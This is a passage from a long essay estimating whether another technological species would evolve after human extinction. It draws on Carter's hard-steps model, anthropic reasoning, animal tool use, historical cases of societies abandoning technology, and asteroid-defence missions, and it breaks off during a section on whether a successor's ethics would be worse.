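Tonn's comparison depended heavily on *r*, the chance that intelligence would evolve again after human extinction, which he thought was low. All the evidence about *r* comes from one planet, where, as far as anyone knows, a technological species has evolved once.

Much of the research is about how often intelligence evolves on a planet that starts without life. On Earth, forests, animals and fairly large brains would already be in place, so the chances of a successor evolving could be much better.

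### How long the Earth stays habitable

The Sun grows brighter as it ages. A warmer Earth weathers its rocks faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, and in most earlier models land plants die from lack of it in about a billion years. Large land animals would die with them. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) found that plants might last 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. Recent data suggest that weathering depends less on temperature than modellers had assumed. If so, the fall in carbon dioxide slows and for a while reverses, and plants survive until the average temperature reaches about 65°C.

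Under less favourable assumptions, the same model predicts that plants will last only about half a billion years. It uses planet-wide averages, so it leaves out changes in cloud cover and cooler refuges near the poles. Animals may have less time than plants. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) expects mammals and birds to die out first once plants fail, because they need so much oxygen, and few of them could live at 65°C anyway.

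Even half a billion years is a long time in animal evolution. Small mammals gave rise to whales, bats and humans in the 66 million years since an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, a period less than a seventh as long.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter concluded from humans' late appearance that intelligence is rare. The speed of evolution has no obvious connection with how fast a star burns its fuel, so intelligence probably takes either much less time to evolve than a star like the Sun allows or much more. If it took much less, humans should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it took much more, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would tend to produce it late, as Earth did.

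In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) calls an evolutionary step hard if it would happen eventually but is unlikely in the time available. He compares it to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with a dozen.

If intelligence needs *n* hard steps and a planet stays habitable for a period *T*, the chance of completing all the steps by time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. On the few planets where every step happens in time, the last step comes, on average, at time *nT*/(*n* + 1). The average gap between steps is *T*/(*n* + 1), and so is the average time between the last step and the end of habitability.

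An hour-long exam with three puzzles works the same way. Students must solve the puzzles in order, and each would take a typical student several days. Almost everyone fails, but the few who solve all three finish them, on average, after 15, 30 and 45 minutes. This is true even if one puzzle is a hundred times harder than the others, because anyone who spends long on it runs out of time and isn't counted in the average.

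On Earth, the number of hard steps, *n*, is roughly the time already used divided by the time left. Water was flowing by 4.4 billion years ago, so if one billion years remain, *n* is 4 or 5. With the longest estimate by Graham and colleagues, 1.86 billion years, it is about 2.4. Carter originally suggested one or two hard steps, when scientists believed that about five billion years remained, and later raised the number to five or six. His six steps are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and human intelligence.

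Humanity's late arrival is thus some evidence that there were hard steps, but it doesn't show how hard they were. A step with a one-in-ten chance would leave the same dates in the evolutionary record as a step with a one-in-a-trillion chance.

If other animals survived human extinction, only the last step on Carter's list would have to happen again. If its average waiting time is *τ* and the time left is *R*, the chance of a repeat is 1 − e^(−*R*/*τ*). Suppose one billion years remain, which makes the whole habitable period about 5.4 billion years. A hard step has an average wait longer than that whole period, so the chance of a repeat is below 17 per cent. With an average wait of 100 billion years, it is 1 per cent. But if the step was easy, with an average wait of 200 million years, the chance is above 99 per cent.

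These figures assume that evolution starts from an average point in Earth's history. Today's animals may be closer to human intelligence than life was at that point, which would raise the chance.

### Estimates that allow for our own existence

Anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did. The inhabitants of a planet with intelligent life would look back on an unbroken series of successes whether such life arose on one planet in ten or one in a trillion trillion. Humans therefore can't treat the Earth as a planet picked at random, or work out how often intelligence evolves from the fact that it evolved here.

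Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, built this problem into a statistical model. They considered up to four transitions: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They assumed that each had a constant yearly chance of happening once the previous one had. To assume little about the average waits, they started by treating every tenfold range between a few minutes and ten billion billion years as equally likely. They then updated these estimates using dates from the fossil record, adjusting for the fact that nobody would be here to study it unless every transition had happened in time.

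The dates are strong evidence against very short average waits, since a transition that took a billion years probably doesn't take 100 million on average, but they are weaker evidence against very long ones. In a version of the model with three transitions (life, cells with nuclei and intelligence), the starting assumptions gave a 27 per cent probability that a planet like the Earth has a better than one-in-a-hundred chance of producing intelligence. Adding the fossil dates reduced that probability to about 0.2 per cent.

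The more extreme results of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues depend heavily on their starting assumptions. Before any fossil evidence was included, their three-transition model already gave a probability of about one half that the chance of intelligence evolving was below one in a trillion. If the model ruled out average waits above 40 billion years, there would be a 10 per cent probability that this chance was better than one in ten. They consider such a limit unrealistic because some transitions may have needed a rare combination among a vast number of possibilities. That is plausible for the first living cell, which natural selection could not have built up gradually, but less clear for a brain that could grow a little in each generation.

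Some philosophers would instead reason from our existence using the self-indication assumption, which favours theories on which more observers exist. If one theory predicts ten civilisations and another ten billion, and they are otherwise equally good, the second becomes a billion times more probable than the first. This would rule out the extremely long waits. But it would also make people nearly certain that the universe is enormous without any astronomical evidence, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not adopt it.

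Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, avoid that result by adding a step. They consider both the probability that someone with exactly their evidence would exist and the probability that a random draw from all observers would pick that person. A crowded universe raises the first probability and lowers the second, so the preference for crowded universes cancels out. They conclude that life's early start on Earth doesn't rule out that life is rare elsewhere.

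The evidence about life's origin has become more hopeful, though. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) uses a date of 4.2 billion years ago for the last common ancestor of all living things, and finds odds of 13 to 1 in favor of life starting quickly in Earth-like conditions. This matters little after human extinction, because life would already exist. Kipping (2020) found odds of only 3 to 2 in favor of intelligence being rare if Earth's history ran again from the beginning.

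### Whether the steps were improbable

Researchers often identify an evolutionary step as hard because it seems to have happened only once. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that a likely event can also leave a single surviving example.

One reason is that other examples may have vanished. More than a billion years ago, an ancestor of today's plants took in a bacterium that could photosynthesise, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know about it.

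Another reason is that the first species to succeed may stop others from following, which Mills and colleagues describe as pulling up the ladder. The first bacteria to make oxygen may have outcompeted any latecomers that had not yet perfected the chemistry. Their oxygen also changed the air so much that life probably could not begin again in the same way.

They explain humanity's late arrival by the slow build-up of oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The air has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. On this account, each earlier step may have been likely once its own conditions were right.

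Carter had considered this explanation and thought that the rise of oxygen, which living things caused, might itself have been a hard step or the result of one. Mills and colleagues reply that it may have followed inevitably from photosynthesis, given enough time, but they don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested a version in which intelligence was impossible until vertebrates lived on land, about 340 million years ago. This made short waits more probable, but the probability of odds worse than one in a trillion was still more than 60 per cent, again partly because their starting assumptions allowed very long waits.

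An evolved successor would not have to wait for oxygen, since the air has been suitable for 400 million years. Humanity is the only technological species to have appeared in that time, and it had to exist for anyone to do the counting. Counting it gives an average wait of about 400 million years, and so a 71 per cent chance of another such species over the next 500 million years and a 92 per cent chance over the next billion. Without it, the record is 400 million years with no technological species.

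Humans may also have prevented rivals from emerging or surviving. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our ancestors drove the others, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction. If so, human extinction would give other species a chance to evolve such intelligence. Competition from humans could explain why we have no rivals now, but not why none appeared in the hundreds of millions of years before humans existed. No evidence of an earlier industrial civilisation has been found, but Mills and colleagues note that one that old might have left no recognisable trace, which weakens the case that none existed.

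### Contingency and convergence

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life were replayed, the chance of anything like human intelligence would be "vanishingly small". He saw evolution as contingent, meaning its course depends on accidents that could easily have gone another way. If the asteroid had missed, for example, dinosaurs might still be the largest land animals.

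Supporters of convergence reply that evolution often produces the same trait independently. Image-forming eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times, and flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Multicellular life has arisen more than 40 times. These cases show that some useful traits are very likely to evolve again, but not that human-like intelligence is one of them.

The two sides sometimes mean different things by "return". No extinct species has ever evolved again, so *Homo sapiens* would not. A comment on *Concepts of existential catastrophe* quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who call the chance of humanity re-evolving minuscule. The comment objects that another intelligent species should count too. The astronomer Carl Sagan made a similar point about aliens. He was looking for any creature that could build a radio telescope, and argued that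 such creatures might evolve in many ways, each unlikely but together quite probable. The biologist Ernst Mayr answered that among thousands of groups of vertebrates, high intelligence had developed in only one small branch of the primates.

The astronomer Frank Drake thought the fossil record showed brains growing steadily in all kinds of animals. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, argues that this trend is mostly an illusion. People pick the trait in which humans are extreme and trace it back through human ancestors, who naturally had less of it. The same method applied to elephants would suggest that evolution favours long noses. In most of the lineages that split off from ours, brains stayed about the same size relative to the body.

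Dolphins and birds are exceptions, since their brains did grow after their ancestors separated from ours. Lineweaver replies that they are not truly independent cases. After more than three billion years of shared ancestry, all these animals inherited the same genes for building and adjusting a head and brain, so they were likely to vary in similar ways. Aliens would not have inherited those genes, and their brains might never grow.

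This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about aliens from dolphins, but it matters much less for a successor that evolves on Earth. Crows and monkeys would still have the shared genes after humans were gone, so larger brains could well evolve again. Crow intelligence is also better evidence than our own of how readily intelligence evolves, because humans would be here to ask the question even if crows had never become intelligent.

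However, human intelligence may need more than a large brain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe a theory that language depends on a particular set of genetic changes, none of which was useful alone. All of them would have had to spread by luck, and that could take an enormously long time to happen again. Other researchers think that language improved gradually, as eyes did, with each small gain helping its users survive. If so, language would be much more likely to evolve again. The disagreement continues. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats symbolic language as one of evolution's great bottlenecks, along with the genetic code.

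No living animal is an obvious candidate to become the next technological species. Live Science's *When humans are gone, what animals might evolve to have our smarts* considers apes, birds, octopuses and social insects. Apes have the best hands, and some crows can bend wire into hooks. Octopuses are skilful with their arms, but their blood carries oxygen poorly, which keeps them in the water, where they couldn't light a fire. Jennifer Mather, who studies octopus intelligence, would bet on ants and termites because they are so tough. Toughness is a good reason to expect them to survive, but a weaker reason to expect them to develop technology such as metallurgy. The geologist Dougal Dixon doubts that nature would "make that mistake twice" by evolving another intelligence like ours.

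The evidence supports fairly high confidence that clever animals would keep evolving, but very little confidence about whether a technological species would arise. The earlier examples used an *r* of 0.3, which is defensible, but so are 0.01 and 0.8. Whether an intelligent species would want to build on a large scale is a separate uncertainty.

### How the cause of extinction matters

If a disease killed every human but spared chimpanzees, the evolutionary path to another technological species would be short. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about 7 million years ago, so our lineage took no longer than that to go from an ape to a technological species. Baboons might also evolve into one. Bell, in *Who Might Replace Us?*, reports the writer Alan Weisman's suggestion that they could take the place of humans, since they have large brains and adapted to the savanna as our ancestors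 did.

If an asteroid killed every large land animal, any new technological species would take much longer to evolve. The survivors might be like those of 66 million years ago, when the ancestors of today's primates were small animals. Humans also have food stores, shelters and tools, so an asteroid big enough to kill all of them would probably destroy far more of the natural world than the one that killed the dinosaurs.

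The contrast may be smaller in practice. Live Science notes that a disaster powerful enough to wipe out humans would probably wipe out chimpanzees as well. Chimpanzees are endangered and can die of human colds, so a virus that reached every human village might well reach chimpanzees too.

If intelligence evolves easily, a longer evolutionary path mainly means delay, because 66 million years is a small part of the time left. If intelligence is hard to evolve, losing the apes could matter much more, because few other animals may be close to it. Disasters can also speed up evolution by removing species that hold others back, as the asteroid did for mammals. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* makes a general case that this can happen.

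*Not all x-risk is the same* therefore separates disasters that kill only humans from those that destroy more. Suppose the chance of a technological successor is 40 per cent after a disease and 10 per cent after an asteroid. If the successor's future would be as good as ours, the disease destroys 60 per cent of the expected value and the asteroid 90 per cent. If a successor would achieve only a quarter as much on average, the losses rise to 90 and 97.5 per cent, so the cause of extinction matters a great deal only if we expect much from the successor.

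### Fuel and ore for a second industrial civilisation

A commenter on *Not all x-risk is the same* doubts that enough accessible fossil fuel would remain for another species to industrialise. Humans mined the coal nearest the surface first, and what is left often lies too deep to mine without engines. A new species might therefore need coal to build the pumps and drills required to mine the rest.

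A species could also start to industrialize without coal. People smelted iron with charcoal for thousands of years, and waterwheels powered early factories, so a species with large forests and fast rivers could reach at least that stage. Generating electricity requires copper wire and magnets, and hydroelectric dams need no coal once built. Progress would probably be slower, because growing wood for charcoal takes up land and a river can't be moved to a mine, but it is hard to show that progress would stop.

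Metals are less of a problem, because mining doesn't destroy them. A city's ruins would contain more copper and iron than most natural rock, and rusted steel is a kind of iron ore. Weisman guesses that human tools could speed up the development of whatever animal dug them up. Over millions of years, though, erosion would scatter much of this metal, and few tools would still be usable.

The time a successor took to evolve would therefore affect how much coal and ore it found. Dead plants still turn into coal when mud buries them, and movements of the Earth's crust form new ores and lift old ones towards the surface, but these processes take tens of millions of years or more. If the descendants of chimpanzees arrived after 7 million years, they could find the easily mined coal gone and little new coal formed. A species that took 100 million years might find new supplies of both coal and ore.

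## Animals and human societies: intelligence without large technology

An intelligent species with plenty of coal and ore might still never build anything bigger than a village. Its members might be unable to, because of their bodies, their habitat or the way they live together. They might have no need to, because they already live well. Or they might be able to build and stand to gain from it, but not want to. Similarly, an island people might have no boats because no trees grow there, because the beach supplies all the food they can eat, or because their religion forbids going to sea. A famine might lead islanders who had lived off the beach to build boats, but those without trees still couldn't, and those whose religion forbids it might still refuse.

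In the earlier calculation, a new species had an even chance of being motivated to use its abilities. Evidence for any such figure has to come from the animals and human societies we know, and their reasons for not building large technology are often hard to tell apart.

### Tools among animals

Some species of sea urchins, insects, octopuses, fish, birds and mammals use tools, but *Tool use as adaptation* (Biro, Haslam and Rutz, 2013) reports tool use in fewer than 1 per cent of animal genera (groups of closely related species). Some animals are capable of more than they do in the wild. Great apes in captivity use tools in more ways than wild apes, perhaps because they have free time, plenty of objects to handle and skilled humans to watch. Haslam calls this the captivity bias.

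Hardship alone doesn't seem to produce tools. Biro and colleagues describe a study in the Republic of Congo which found that chimpanzees didn't use tools more when their preferred fruit was scarce. The chimpanzees used tools when there were termites, ants or honey to collect. If that is typical, an intelligent species facing hardship won't necessarily invent tools to overcome it, and a lack of need can only partly explain why most animals have so few tools.

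### Dolphins and whales

In Shark Bay, Western Australia, some bottlenose dolphins wear sponges over their beaks while they search the rough seabed for hidden fish. Most of these dolphins are female, and they seem to learn the habit from their mothers. *The Ecological Conditions That Favor Tool Use and Innovation* counts only 54 sponge users in the eastern part of the bay, where they hunt in deep channels for prey that echolocation detects poorly. In *Why Do Dolphins Carry Sponges?*, Mann, Sargeant and colleagues (2008) found that sponge users had about as many calves as other dolphins, although they spent much of their time using sponges. This fits the explanation that most dolphins don't need sponges.

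Humpback whales make a more elaborate tool. A whale swims in a circle below a swarm of krill, blowing a rising curtain of bubbles, and then makes smaller rings inside the first. Szabo, Bejder and colleagues filmed whales in Alaska from drones and attached sensors to five of them (*Solitary humpback whales manufacture bubble-nets as tools to increase prey intake*, 2024). The nets had up to six rings, and the whales placed the bubbles closer together in the innermost one. On average the outer ring enclosed about seven times the area of the inner ring, so a whale could catch about seven times as much krill in a mouthful without working harder. That figure assumes that no krill escape, because nobody could safely measure them inside the net. In wider surveys, only 21 of 742 whales were making nets alone.

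Sperm whales communicate in groups of clicks called codas. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, found that the clicks also differ in a way that resembles how human vowels differ, and that whales exchange these patterns in dialogues. The system is therefore richer than researchers had thought, but nobody yet knows what the patterns mean, so the finding doesn't show that whales can discuss a plan.

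Living in the sea keeps these animals from developing large technology, however clever they are. Streamlined bodies are bad at gripping, water slows a hammer blow, and an animal in open water has almost nothing to pick up. Above all, fire won't burn there. Balbi and Frank (2023), in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, point out that copper melts at 1,083°C and iron at 1,535°C, and that early metalworkers reached those temperatures by burning wood or charcoal in air. Open fires also need more oxygen than small mammals probably do, so intelligent animals could evolve in water, or in air with too little oxygen for fire, and make tools without ever developing metalworking. Balbi and Frank mention volcanic heat as a conceivable substitute, but the hottest known springs on the seabed are well below 500°C.

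A statistical argument supports the same conclusion. Planets and moons covered by ocean seem to be far more common in our galaxy than those with both land and sea. *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans* (Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan, 2023) calculates that if oceans were as good as land for producing technological species, the odds of one like ours arising on land would be between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Humans arose on land, so oceans are probably worse. But this argument treats humanity as a random draw from all technological species, and a single draw can't show how much worse oceans are, or why.

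Physical inability is enough to explain why dolphins and whales have not developed large technology. They have no hands and nowhere dry to light a fire, and we have no way to find out whether they would want to build ships if they had both.

### Elephants, octopuses and crows

Elephants live on land, where fire is possible, and their trunks can lift a log or pick up a peanut. They also live for decades in close families. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* reviews evidence that they solve new problems and remember well. It repeats a story that captive elephants stuff mud into the bells round their necks, perhaps so that their handlers can't find them at night. This is only an anecdote, and the mud might get there in other ways.

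The evidence on self-control is better. In *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task*, elephants learned to reach round an opaque box for a reward. The experimenters then gave them a transparent box with holes in the front, so they could see and smell the food. The elephants kept reaching round it without slowing down, much as great apes and crows do in similar tests. Any long project requires its builders to pass up something they could have now, but resisting food for a few seconds is very different from saving timber for a bridge that will take ten years to build.

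Wild elephants use tools. *Data-Driven Inference Reveals Distinct and Conserved Dynamic Pathways of Tool Use Emergence* reports that they plug water holes they have dug, which keeps rivals from drinking. Neither their habitat nor their social life clearly rules out further tool use. But an adult elephant has few predators and spends most of the day eating plants it can pull up without tools. Lack of need is a more plausible explanation for elephants than for any of the other animals, but elephants may instead be unable to work out how to combine one tool with another. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the wild.

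Octopuses can manipulate objects with their eight arms, and some use pieces of coral to wedge oysters open. But most species live for only a year or two and are largely solitary, and a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch. Each octopus therefore has to work things out for itself and doesn't pass on what it learns. This would make it hard for octopuses to accumulate technology even if they could light fires underwater.

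Crows can learn from each other and live on land. New Caledonian crows cut pieces from plants, strip them and shape them into tools for pulling out grubs. Researchers dispute how much thought this involves. *The irreconcilability of insight* collects the definitions researchers have used when they credit crows, apes and monkeys with insight. Some definitions require the animal to picture a solution before acting, while others require only that it suddenly combine actions it had already learned. A crow could meet the second kind of definition without foreseeing anything.

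A crow's main disadvantages in building large technology are its beak and its size. It has no hands to hold one stone while striking it with another, and it can't carry enough wood to keep a furnace going. Over millions of years, though, its descendants might grow larger and give up flight. A dolphin's descendants would have to leave the water, which would be a much larger change.

In experiments that Biro and colleagues summarise, children aged four to seven had trouble inventing a simple new tool, even with extra time and a chance to handle the materials. Watching someone make one helped. Human technology seems to depend at least as much on copying as on individual brilliance, so a species of highly intelligent but solitary animals might never get past the octopus's level of technology.

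### The slow start of human technology

Copying didn't produce rapid progress for most of human history. Tonn stresses that even the simplest tools took millions of years to develop, and that technology has advanced rapidly for only the last 150 to 200 years.

From about 1.75 million years ago until roughly 200,000 years ago, early humans made handaxes, stones worked on both faces, often into a teardrop shape. Many later handaxes are thinner and more symmetrical and took more skill to make, so archaeologists now see slow improvement in a period that popular accounts describe as more than a million years without a new idea. Stone also survives much better than wood. At Kalambo Falls in Zambia, archaeologists found two logs that someone had shaped to fit together about 476,000 years ago, long before our species existed. Haslam makes a similar point about captive apes. If living apes can do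 more than they show in the wild, extinct humans could probably do more than we can tell from their stone tools.

Progress in stone tools was still extremely slow. The toolmakers belonged to several species, some with much smaller brains than ours, and probably lived in small groups that could easily lose a discovery. It is therefore a reasonable guess that they could not have improved their tools much faster. They may also have had little need for anything better, because a handaxe is good at cutting up a carcass. Nobody can tell from a stone whether its maker had thought of a different design and rejected it.

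Human history is more useful evidence because intelligence has stayed roughly constant throughout it. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but took up farming only in about the last 12,000. People then began farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of each other. A change in climate explains this timing better than a sudden change of motivation, which would have had to occur on different continents by coincidence. On this explanation, the climate of the last ice age was too dry and changeable for farming to be worthwhile, and farming became practical when the climate settled. If so, people as intelligent as we are spent most of their history without the technology on which cities depend, for reasons that had little to do with what they wanted.

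### Societies that gave up a technology

Three cases often serve as proof that a society can turn its back on technology. In each, the popular version is partly wrong.

Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven fleets from Ming China to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The court then stopped sending these fleets, which were an expensive display of imperial power, at a time when officials were more worried about the Mongols to the north. Chinese merchants kept sailing to South-East Asia, often illegally, because the court had restricted private voyages since 1371 and didn't legalise much of their trade until 1567. Historians also have no good evidence for the popular story that China burned its ships en masse. China could have sent more fleets, but the people who controlled the treasury didn't want to, even though many merchants still wanted to sail.

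The story about Japan comes largely from Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Japanese smiths copied Portuguese firearms after 1543 and made them in huge numbers during the civil wars. Perrin argued that under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, the Japanese chose to go back to the sword. Later historians, including David Howell, found that guns were widespread in the Tokugawa countryside. Farmers used them to scare off or kill the wild boar and deer that ate their crops, and feudal lords kept guns in their armouries. The government controlled who could make and own firearms, but the main reason they improved so little was more than two centuries of peace. Japan rearmed within a few decades of the arrival of American warships in 1853, which suggests that it had lacked the need for better weapons rather than the ability to make them.

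Tasmania is the most disputed case. Rising seas cut it off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and the archaeologist Rhys Jones found that its people later stopped making bone tools and eating fish. He took this as a sign of decline. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered an explanation that didn't involve any lack of intelligence. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few improve on the original by luck, and a larger population has more of these lucky learners. Average skill changes in each generation by

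−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, *α* is how much skill a typical copy loses, and *β* is how much the copies vary. If *α* is nine times *β*, skill declines in any population below about 4,500. Estimates of Tasmania's population before Europeans came are often around 4,000, so on these numbers its people would gradually have lost their hardest crafts.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of *α* to *β*, which nobody has measured. If *α* is only eight times *β*, the threshold falls to about 1,700 people, and Tasmanian skills should have improved. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Biro and colleagues report that population size helped to predict the variety of tools among societies that produced their own food. Among North American hunter-gatherers, the better predictor was how often food was likely to run out. The Tasmanians were also hunter-gatherers, and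 they may have stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more fat for less work. Claims that they could not make fire rest on scant reports by colonists, which later scholars have challenged. Henrich's mechanism might still matter for a successor that lived in small, scattered groups, since it could keep losing what it had learned despite its intelligence.

### Why industrial growth began so late

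Sustained industrial growth began in Britain in the eighteenth century, within the last 0.1 per cent of our species' history. Economic historians disagree about why, and the main explanations have different implications for a successor intelligence.

Robert Allen emphasises prices. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that replaced workers by burning coal could make money in Britain but would have lost money in France or India. On this account, people elsewhere did not need the machines. One difficulty is that hand spinning was the first major trade that machines took over, and Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that hand spinners, most of them women and children, earned very little.

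Joel Mokyr gives a cultural explanation in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). He argues that European thinkers came to believe that knowledge of nature could improve ordinary life, and that they exchanged their findings across a continent that no single ruler controlled. This comes closest to an explanation based on motivation. But the French shared these beliefs, so Mokyr also has to appeal to Britain's unusual supply of skilled mechanics.

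The third account is about institutions. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that once Parliament limited the Crown's power in 1688, investors no longer had to fear that the king would take their money. Gregory Clark replied that property in England had been fairly secure long before then, and that the returns investors asked for hardly changed. Growth also took most of another century to speed up. The dispute is still open. Leading defenders of the institutional view won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, and Mokyr shared it in 2025.

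Few scholars now think that Asia simply stagnated while Europe advanced. In 2000 Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the richest part of China, around the mouth of the Yangzi, was about as prosperous as England until nearly 1800. More recent estimates suggest that the region fell behind about a century earlier, but it still had a sophisticated commercial economy, with no industrial revolution under way.

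If institutions matter, classifying a species as motivated or unmotivated is too simple. Every member might want better machines, but none might build them because the local chief would seize whatever they made. The problem would then be the species' organisation, which is part of its capability. A small change could be enough to fix it, such as a weaker chief in one valley.

Intelligence doesn't guarantee large technology, since people with brains like ours lived without it for almost 300,000 years. But human history can't show how likely another species would be to build it, because industrial growth began once and then spread too fast for any other society to start it independently. Perhaps China would have industrialised by 2100 if Britain had not, or perhaps nobody ever would have. Other animals don't help much in estimating the likelihood either, since none of them combines hands, fire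 and language, and an evolved successor clever enough to matter might have all three.

### Asteroid defence as a test of humanity

Present-day humans can build on a large scale, so they offer a better test of motivation. In 2007 Tonn cited asteroid defence as an example of a technology the world lacked and would not have soon. He complained that people who think only a few years ahead use this as a reason to spend little on it, which keeps it from ever being developed.

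On 26 September 2022, NASA crashed a 580-kilogram spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that circles a larger one called Didymos. To succeed, the mission had to change the time Dimorphos takes to circle Didymos by at least 73 seconds. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (Richardson, Agrusa and colleagues, 2025) gives the actual change as 33 minutes, from 11.92 hours to 11.37. The impact changed the asteroid's speed along its orbit by about 2.7 millimetres a second. Debris flying off the surface pushed Dimorphos backwards like rocket exhaust, so it received between 2.2 and 4.9 times the spacecraft's momentum. The range is wide because nobody had measured the asteroid's mass.

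The impact also slightly changed the path of both asteroids round the Sun, according to a March 2026 study (University of Illinois, *NASA mission changed orbit of asteroid around Sun*). Volunteers in several countries helped to detect the change by timing 22 occasions when Didymos passed in front of a star. NASA reports that the pair's 770-day orbit changed by 0.15 seconds, the first time a human-made object has measurably changed a body's path round the Sun.

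The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached the asteroids in November 2026 to examine the damage. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) describes a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos. Dimorphos used to keep one face towards Didymos, as the Moon does towards the Earth, but now it tumbles. Hera also found hundreds of boulders moving around the pair, which surprised the scientists. Hera's measurements should show how far engineers can rely on a similar push against another asteroid.

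China is studying a test of its own. A spacecraft would hit an asteroid only about 30 metres wide at around 9 kilometres a second, to find out whether the asteroid changes course or breaks up (Sun, 2026, *China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense*).

None of these asteroids threatened the Earth. People paid for DART because of a danger that might not arrive for centuries, so the mission is good evidence that humans can act on foresight. It is weaker evidence of how much they will sacrifice, because it cost about 325 million dollars, or roughly four cents for each person alive.

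It also does not show that humanity could stop an asteroid large enough to end civilisation. Over 20 years, a change of 2.7 millimetres a second adds up to about 1,700 kilometres, and orbital motion can roughly triple that, to a little less than the Earth's radius of 6,400 kilometres. A few such spacecraft might therefore be enough to deflect an asteroid the size of Dimorphos. An equally dense asteroid one kilometre wide would have about 300 times the mass. The same impact would move it by less than 20 kilometres in that time, so defenders would need hundreds of spacecraft, much heavier ones, or nuclear explosives.

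They would also have to detect an asteroid before it hit. Astronomers had found nearly 40,000 asteroids and comets near the Earth's orbit by April 2025, but scientists told ABC News in *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026) that there are still too few sensitive telescopes to find all the dangerous ones. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to look for dark asteroids that are hard to see from the ground. Astronomers already know how to build the instruments they need, and mainly lack the money.

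### Half a century without a crewed flight to the Moon

Crewed flight to the Moon shows that a society can stop doing something when the will fades. The last Apollo astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody went back until April 2026, when NASA's Artemis II mission took four astronauts round the Moon without landing. *Artemis II* (Howarth and Ling, 2026) describes the flight as a rehearsal. The next mission, planned for 2027, will stay in Earth orbit to practise docking, and *NASA reveals Artemis 3 astronaut crew* (Dinner, 2026) gives 2028 as the planned date for a landing.

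Money explains much of the gap. NASA received more than 4 per cent of the United States' federal budget in the mid-1960s, when the country was racing the Soviet Union, and receives less than half a per cent today. The need had also declined, because the race was over and robots could bring back Moon rock without risking anyone's life. People spent those decades sending probes to every planet and building a space station, so it would be unfair to conclude that they had simply lost interest in space.

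But a country that no longer wants to do something can lose the ability to do it. After the factories stopped making Apollo's rocket, the Saturn V, the United States had no way of sending people to the Moon, and a president who changed his mind could not have ordered a flight for the following year. Engineers had to design and test a new rocket and capsule. The same could happen to other programmes. The Planetary Society's *84 NASA missions at risk under new proposal* describes a budget proposal that would cancel more than 50 missions and cut NASA's workforce by thousands.

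An interruption of 50 years does little harm if the next dangerous asteroid is 10,000 years away. Settling a planet around another star would be harder to sustain, since Tonn's timescale for it is tens of thousands of years or more and Apollo kept its political support for about ten years. Tonn also describes a future in which a small number of people live happily on an Earth full of other species, but have used up its concentrated fuels or forgotten their science. They would not need large technology while the Earth stayed pleasant, but they would be unable to build it if conditions worsened.

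## Whether a successor's ethics would be worse

A successor able and willing to build on a large scale could spread kindness or cruelty across the galaxy. The value of an evolved successor's future, called *S* in the earlier comparison with humans, would depend largely on the successor's ethics. Living animals and human history give some evidence about what an evolved successor might care about. Much of the debate about artificial successors concerns whether a very intelligent mind would have to be good.

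### Darwin's bees

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once it was about as intelligent as a human. Social instincts lead an animal to enjoy company, to feel some sympathy for its companions and to help them. With a better memory, it would feel dissatisfied whenever it remembered acting on a brief urge against these lasting feelings. A monkey that stole a friend's food, for example, would soon stop being hungry but would still want the friendship. Once the animals had language, they could tell each other how to behave, and habit would strengthen their obedience.

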